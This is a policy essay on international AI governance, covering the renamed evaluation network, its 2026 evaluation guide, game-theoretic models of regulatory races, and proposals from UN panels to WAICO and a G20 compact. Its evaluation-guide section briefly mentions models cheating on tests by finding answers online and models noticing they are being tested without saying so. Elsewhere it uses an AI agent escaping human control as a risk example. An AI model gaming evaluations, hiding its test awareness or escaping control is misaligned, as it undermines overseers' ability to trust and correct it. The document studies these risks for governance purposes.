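The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, reports that members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed the group's new name at a meeting in San Diego the week before. It attributes the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with AI, and presents public trust as vital to the adoption of AI. The UK became the Network's coordinator at the same time.

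The announcement does not explain why the word "safety" was dropped. Britain and the United States had both removed it from their institutes' names earlier that year, so the old name no longer suited the two best-known members. American aims had also changed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) described the purpose of American participation as furthering practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The 2024 mission statement contains no aim comparable to countering authoritarian influence.

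The new name fits much of the Network's earlier work, since the pilot exercise tested mathematics and reading, but the second and third exercises covered safeguards and harmful behaviour. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the third. Since the renaming, the Network has mainly produced documents about methods.

The first of these came out of the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. The members left five questions open:

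- Should an evaluation always start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- Which details should they keep secret?
- How flexible should standard report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of just the model?

### The Seoul meeting and the guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, with companies and civil society groups present. They had just completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, including firms that test AI for businesses and governments. It builds on the American draft NIST AI 800-2.

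It asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark. "Ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to test, while "mathematical reasoning" is too abstract for any test to measure directly. Evaluators should then check whether the benchmark is too easy, whether the model may have seen the answers in training, and whether the questions measure the chosen ability.

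To keep results comparable, the guide says evaluators should always score different models in the same way. They may prompt the models differently if they want to know the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. With this rule, the three reading scores in the pilot would still have differed, but readers would have known that the institutes were measuring somewhat different things.

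The guide also adopts AISI's practice of keeping the questions for tuning separate from those for scoring. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore the model's behaviour, typically 70 to 80 per cent to tune their prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. This makes the final score less precise, especially on small benchmarks. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune with 145 and score with 50. A final score of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, compared with about 6 if all 200 questions were scored. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and advises evaluators to consider the absolute number of questions in each group.

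Other recommendations address problems from the joint tests. Evaluators should check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample, start with small runs to catch errors, and keep full logs. They should look for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online. They should also report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, although a model may notice this without mentioning it.

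The guide does not settle how to detect awareness that a model does not reveal, whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute has since suggested an answer to the last question, advising evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

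The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although shared approaches to interpreting tests were the mission statement's example of guidance. Two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The members plan to work on agents next. A guide to interpretation would be harder to agree on, because it would bring the members closer to saying how much risk is acceptable.

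### Proposals for a firmer structure

Before the San Francisco meeting, several researchers suggested how to turn a loose group into a working organisation. Adan and colleagues, writing for IAPS, proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with established institutes, and would have voting rights and full access to shared resources. Associate members would be countries just starting work on AI safety, which could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. Selected Chinese institutions might also be observers, or China itself might be an associate member.

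One proposal for the network includes a small secretariat, with permanent places for the best-developed institutes and rotating places for others. Members would begin by sharing low-risk information, such as testing software and definitions of an AI incident. They might also share some test results, though companies could become less willing to cooperate if they expected ten governments to see their results.

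Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to companies' unreleased models. The models are highly sensitive, companies and the leading institutes would probably prefer to deal with each other directly, and the Network cannot pressure a company that refuses. The advice still seems right, given the risk of theft, but it leaves most members dependent on what the few institutes with access choose to tell them.

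CSIS gave more practical advice, recommending a few achievable projects, a clear statement of goals, and meetings about every six months. It also noted that members were by default deciding by consensus or opting in to projects, which keeps relations friendly but makes collective action difficult.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compared three kinds of secretariat. One that rotated between countries would share influence but might lose continuity. A permanent one in a single country would be stable, though other countries might see it as biased. An organisation such as the OECD or the United Nations could provide legitimacy and funding but might react slowly. The article also proposed a joint response to AI incidents and mutual recognition of evaluations.

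| Proposal | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Statement of goals | Adopted in November 2024, in general terms |
| Meetings about every six months | Roughly followed in 2026 |
| Working groups | Partly adopted, as "tracks" |
| Secretariat | Partly adopted, with Britain as coordinator |
| Tiers of membership | No public sign |
| Standing joint fund | No public sign |
| Formal channel for sharing test results | No public sign |
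| Mutual recognition of evaluations | No public sign |
| Joint response to incidents | No public sign |

GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that Singapore co-leads a testing and evaluation track, which is part of the evidence that the Network has working groups. Some members may share results privately, and Britain and Canada have their own arrangement for sensitive reports. Still, the Network has mostly adopted the inexpensive, non-binding proposals.

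Britain's coordination of the Network is closest to a permanent secretariat in one country. It is practical because AISI has the most money and staff, and it gives Britain a modest version of the hub it wanted in 2023. It also makes the Network's continuity depend on one government's budget and priorities.

### Comparable measurements

The Network has a respectable record as a scientific collaboration. It has found and published specific reasons why competent testers get different results, and has based advice on some of them. Few other groups could have assembled native speakers and technical staff from so many governments. The tests used few resources compared with what ten institutes would have spent discovering the same mistakes separately.

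The network has not yet shown that its members can reliably produce comparable results on the dangers that worry them most. The clearest case of several institutes independently scoring the same model and then reconciling their results is the pilot, which used easy public benchmarks. Singapore ran most of the second test and much of the third. Three institutes took part in the hacking tests, but these used older public exercises far simpler than AISI's current cyber ranges. There is also no published evidence that evaluators who follow the 2026 guide get more similar results than those who don't.

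The obvious next step is to repeat the pilot with harder material. Several institutes could test the same open-weight model for hacking ability without seeing each other's scores, and publish their results before and after comparing methods. If the scores agreed before the comparison, governments would have good reason to accept each other's work. If they didn't, the guide would need revising.

### Restraining dangerous development

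The Network has done almost nothing directly to restrain dangerous development. Anyone could already download all the models it has named in its joint tests, and no joint test is publicly known to have delayed a release. Membership did not protect AISI's access in September 2026, because the Network's mission statement does not forbid one member's government from interfering with another's testing.

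Defenders of the Network can fairly reply that its members never promised restraint. A technical group that tried to block products would probably lose the companies' cooperation, and perhaps the United States as a member. Regular contact may also help institutes warn each other quickly in a crisis, though the public would see little evidence of this. The danger is that governments cite the Network as evidence that they are coordinating on AI safety, when they are coordinating on test methods and each country and company remains free to act as it likes.

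Comparable measurements would still matter to any government that wanted to go further. Suppose several countries agreed to block models that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous ability. If their institutes' scores differed as much as they did in the pilot's reading test, the American institute would report 82.7 and block the model, while the British one would report 73.3 and let it through. The countries would need to agree on how to run the test before they could enforce the limit, and the Network is the most suitable existing group to settle that. They would also need to decide who must act on the result, which the Network's members have so far avoided.

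## Proposals for an international body and a G20 agreement

No international body has power over frontier AI, but politicians, scientists and companies have proposed several, from panels that would review evidence to inspectorates that would visit data centres. Britain wants to start with an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency it takes over in December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for the agreement on 30 November 2026.

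The case for going beyond national institutes rests on limits that even a very good one faces. It can tell its own government that a model is dangerous, but it can't restrain a foreign developer, and its government may not want to restrain domestic developers while foreign ones continue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that works under a United Nations mandate, found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN could provide the answer if its members were willing to act.

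### Two versions of a race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when cooperation between institutes is enough. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. The payoffs below are illustrative, not estimates. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
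| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. Lax rules are therefore one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose lax rules and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

Suppose lax rules also risk an accident that would hurt the lax country itself, such as an AI agent escaping human control. The lax country's payoff when the other country is strict then falls from 4 to 2.5.

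| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A is lax | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best by matching the other's rules, whether strict or lax, so the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from strict rules and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from lax ones. Strict rules are better for A only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

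Shared test results can help here by raising *p*, if they show that B tests its models and holds back dangerous ones, or by lowering the payoff from being lax, if they show that the danger is worse than A thought. If that payoff falls from 2.5 to 2, A needs to be only a little over 50 per cent confident in B. But results showing that B is careless give A a reason to be careless too.

In the first game, knowing more about B doesn't help, because lax rules are one point better for A at every value of *p*. The countries need enforcement, which changes the payoffs. If a lax country faces a penalty of *F* points and inspectors catch it with probability *d*, strict rules are better when *d* × *F* is more than 1. Inspectors must therefore catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2 points, or more than a quarter if it is 4.

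Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each could stay strict as long as the other did. With the first game's numbers, this can work if a country values each future round at least half as much as the one before. It fails if one side expects its lead in AI to be permanent, since the other would have no later round to punish it in.

The two games probably describe different dangers. An agent that escapes control threatens the country that built it as well as everyone else, as in the second game. A lead in AI hacking tools is more like the first game, since the country that holds it gains at others' expense. This suggests that international agreements should first cover loss of control and incident reporting, where governments have the least reason to cheat.

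### Four models

| Model | Who proposes it | Function | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The Bletchley governments and the UN, which have each set one up | Review the evidence | None |
| Joint laboratory like CERN | Blair and Hague, loosely, in 2023 | Do research together, and perhaps build models | None over outside companies |
| Inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | OpenAI executives, among others | Set standards and check that countries and companies follow them | Access to models, records or data centres |
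| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Spread technology and coordinate rules | None in its founding functions |

### Scientific panels

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI. Britain brought together its authors, and more than thirty governments nominated its advisers, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). The UN panel covers more subjects, from farming to child safety, and its members come from every region. It is allowed to record what scientists agree and disagree about, but not to tell governments what to do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

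People often compare such panels with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gave governments a common set of facts to negotiate over. Panels can do the same for AI, and so make the danger in the second game harder to dismiss. But AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without any company's permission. AI also changes faster than the climate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence governments need may arrive too late for them to act on it. The panel plans to update its findings during the year and publish short briefs. These should inform governments sooner, but they won't give the panel access to unreleased models. AI safety institutes could supply some of the missing evidence if companies and governments let them.

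The UN panel's work feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July. A few days earlier, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had told governments not to wait, because the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they would have (United Nations, 2026). In consultations before the meeting, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level and stressed adoption and growth. Tanner and colleagues also note that the dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A participant in their discussion thought the UN could at best coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks.

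### A joint laboratory

CERN let European countries build particle accelerators that none of them could easily have afforded alone. A CERN for AI would pool money, chips and researchers. In its most ambitious form, it would build frontier models itself so that its members did not have to race each other. In the two-country game, this would remove each country's choice of whether to be lax, because neither would have a separate project.

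The comparison with CERN fails because CERN has no commercial rivals. AI companies have enormous computing resources and would compete with a public laboratory unless governments stopped them. CERN also publishes its results, but publishing research on how a model helps to design a pathogen would be reckless.

A smaller laboratory that worked only on safety, for example by developing tests and ways to interpret models, would be cheaper and less dangerous. But it would need access to the companies' best models, so it would face the same problem as Britain's AISI, and it would have to satisfy more governments.

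### An inspectorate

OpenAI's executives have invoked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at least twice in 2026. In May Chris Lehane told reporters that a similar body for AI could include China and could be created by connecting the American center with other countries' institutes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks impartially, and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

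Nuclear inspectors track uranium, which is physical and hard to enrich, whereas anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them. SiliconANGLE adds that outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre, so they can't easily tell whether a laboratory is following the rules or secretly pushing ahead with development.

The political differences between nuclear and AI inspections are even greater than the physical ones. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their weapons, and the others accepted inspections in return for a promise of help with civil nuclear power. An AI inspectorate would have to start by inspecting the leading countries. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The IAEA also can't punish violators, but it can refer them to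 the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

Altman's offer of access resembles the nuclear bargain. In the first game, a reward of more than one point for being strict works as well as a penalty for being lax. Access might persuade countries that want American models and have no frontier developers, but it would do little to persuade China, which has its own. The June export order also showed that Washington can cut off access overnight, so even willing countries might doubt that they would keep it.

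### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Only China's proposal has produced a treaty for a new organisation. On 16 July 2026, foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (*29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, The Next Web, 2026). Fudan University (2026) lists seven more countries that signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. Countries can evidently join both WAICO and the Network, since Kenya is a founder of the first and a member of the second.

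According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO will cover only civilian AI. It will train people, encourage open-source development, coordinate rules and technical standards, and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. None of the functions he lists involves testing models or inspecting developers, so the organisation is closer to a development agency than to the IAEA.

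Some of the agreement's terms are odd. It takes effect after only three countries ratify it. Its council tries to decide by consensus, but if it cannot, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. With all 29 founders as members, a quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would then be enough (Magliveras says 13). With three members, a quorum would be two, and Magliveras warns that one vote could decide, but this would happen only if the other member present abstained, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. Companies and individuals may also give the organisation money if the council approves.

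Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 takes it more seriously. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that institutions gain influence by training officials and setting standards, and that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She adds that it could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models, which people around the world are downloading. Encouraging such testing would be the most useful thing WAICO could do for safety, but its founders have not promised to do so.

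### Burnham's four principles

Burnham's plan asks less of governments than an inspectorate would, because the G20 cannot compel anyone. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact" on AI:

1. Control. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Transparency. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
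3. Independent verification. Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI for good. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations. AISI was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, the last under the American presidency.

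The first three principles describe much of what the institutes already test or ask for. An agreement would add to this if it made them binding. "Quick" could mean within five days, as the EU's code of practice normally expects for a serious cyberattack, or whenever the company is ready. The fourth principle is so broad that almost any government could sign it.

The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis on 4 December, reported that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. At Brown's London summit in 2009, leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards that national regulators then apply. The board has no legal power over governments or banks. It is a better precedent for Burnham's plan than the IAEA, because national bodies do most of the work. But by 2009 banks had already failed, so governments already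 accepted that the danger was shared, and most countries had financial regulators with binding powers, which most AI safety institutes lack.

The timetable is also slow. G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, The Straits Times reported. If models keep improving at the pace AISI has measured, they will be much better at hacking by then.

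Britain also has a credibility problem, because it will be asking other countries to let independent experts check developers when no British law gives such experts access. The government will seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But the EU has already passed its own law, and Britain could require companies to report serious incidents without putting itself at much of a disadvantage. Waiting makes some sense for stricter rules if passing them alone would only send companies elsewhere, as ministers may fear.

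### Washington, Beijing and the companies

Neither the United States nor China seems to have responded publicly in detail to the four principles by early December, but both had already shown their preferences. Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said the United States would ask them not to create any new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Canada had signalled it would put more weight on public trust and safety.

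The United States got most of what it wanted in the G20 (2026) statement, in which ministers called on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", and affirmed that consumers would decide which models best met their needs. The wording on sovereignty also appears in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the ministers endorsed at the same meeting. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that later that month Burnham used his first speech to the UN to promote his plan for global rules, which Trump rejects. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block any text it dislikes.

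The September statement leaves Burnham some room, because it allows members to take part in international discussions and encourages them to "advance measurement science for AI". A compact limited to common tests and incident reports might fit within those terms. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, used 71 official G20 documents to argue that the group had quietly built up cooperation on AI over nine years. That record makes some agreed text likely, though not one with firm duties.

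China joined the consensus in September. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* interprets this as tactical, since China and the United States both benefit from weak outside limits on their companies. Two countries in the first game would behave the same way. China also has WAICO, and at the UN it presented its cheap open models as a public good. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes to bridge the gap by presenting Britain as an "honest broker". But in his UN speech he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, which will make it harder to convince China that Britain is neutral.

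The leading American companies say they want international standards, preferably under American leadership. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. PYMNTS compared it to a "NATO for AI" because it would exclude China and focus on security threats. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* also supports a leading American role in setting common standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for something stricter than Altman's forum and closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly.

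A company gives up very little by supporting a body that does not exist, and a forum that the industry helps to design could weaken the case for tougher national laws. Analysts at Brookings, a think tank, therefore argued that the G7 should accept the companies' offer to help set standards only if the result is enforceable. The companies may well be sincere, since a developer that fears a race has good reason to want rules that also bind its rivals.

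Burnham also faces doubts at home. Enikos mentions divisions within the government and says some of his more technically minded colleagues were scornful when he called it unbelievable how much the issue had grown in his four months in office. The prime minister came to the subject recently and could lose interest just as quickly, though he has promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI himself.

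### Objections and replies

Verification is the biggest practical problem. Inspectors could start with computing power, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips, and the UN panel notes that a small number of countries control critical parts of the chip supply chain. But inspectors who find a data centre still do not know what it is being used for, and developers can greatly improve an existing model with far less computing power than it took to train. Inspectors would also need logs, incident reports and staff interviews, and might still miss a secret project. The game suggests that they need not catch every violation if the penalty is large enough, but no one has proposed a penalty that the United States and China would both accept.

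States that lead in AI also want to keep their lead. The Next Web observes that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from oversight than countries with none. Altman answers that rival powers have governed dangerous technologies together before. The IAEA did begin its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals, but it did not stop either of them. A first AI agreement would probably have to cover narrower dangers, such as agents that accidentally attack other countries' networks, rather than limit the race itself.

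Another fear is that a world body would concentrate power. This concern applies most to a joint laboratory, which might hold the strongest models and have no competitor to expose its mistakes. An inspectorate that held no models would be less dangerous, especially if it published its findings and no single government could direct it. Power over AI is also already concentrated. According to ITU, Bengio said commercial and geopolitical interests were "largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI.

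International organisations can also be slow. *Safer together* warned that hosting the institutes' network at the UN or the OECD could draw attention away from frontier risks, because such bodies must balance many national interests. An organisation designed now might suit today's models but be hard to change later. One remedy is to limit the agreement to basic duties, such as reporting incidents and allowing independent checks, and let technical staff revise the tests every few months, the kind of work the institutes already do.

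National institutes could also supply the inspectors. Lehane's proposal suggests this, and the IAEA offers some precedent, since its inspectors start from records that national authorities keep. If so, defenders of national institutes have a good reply to critics who want an international body instead, because such a body would need the institutes' experienced testers.

A country's own institute cannot be the only one to inspect its companies. CAISSI has a small budget and reportedly answers informally to the White House, while China's coalition has no testing staff of its own. Neither government would have much reason to trust the other's testers if they reported no problems. Results from both a domestic team and a foreign team would be more convincing. CAISSI and a team from Singapore or South Korea might test an American model, while CAICT and a team from a country that both sides accept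 might test a Chinese one. The two teams would test the same version separately and then compare scores.
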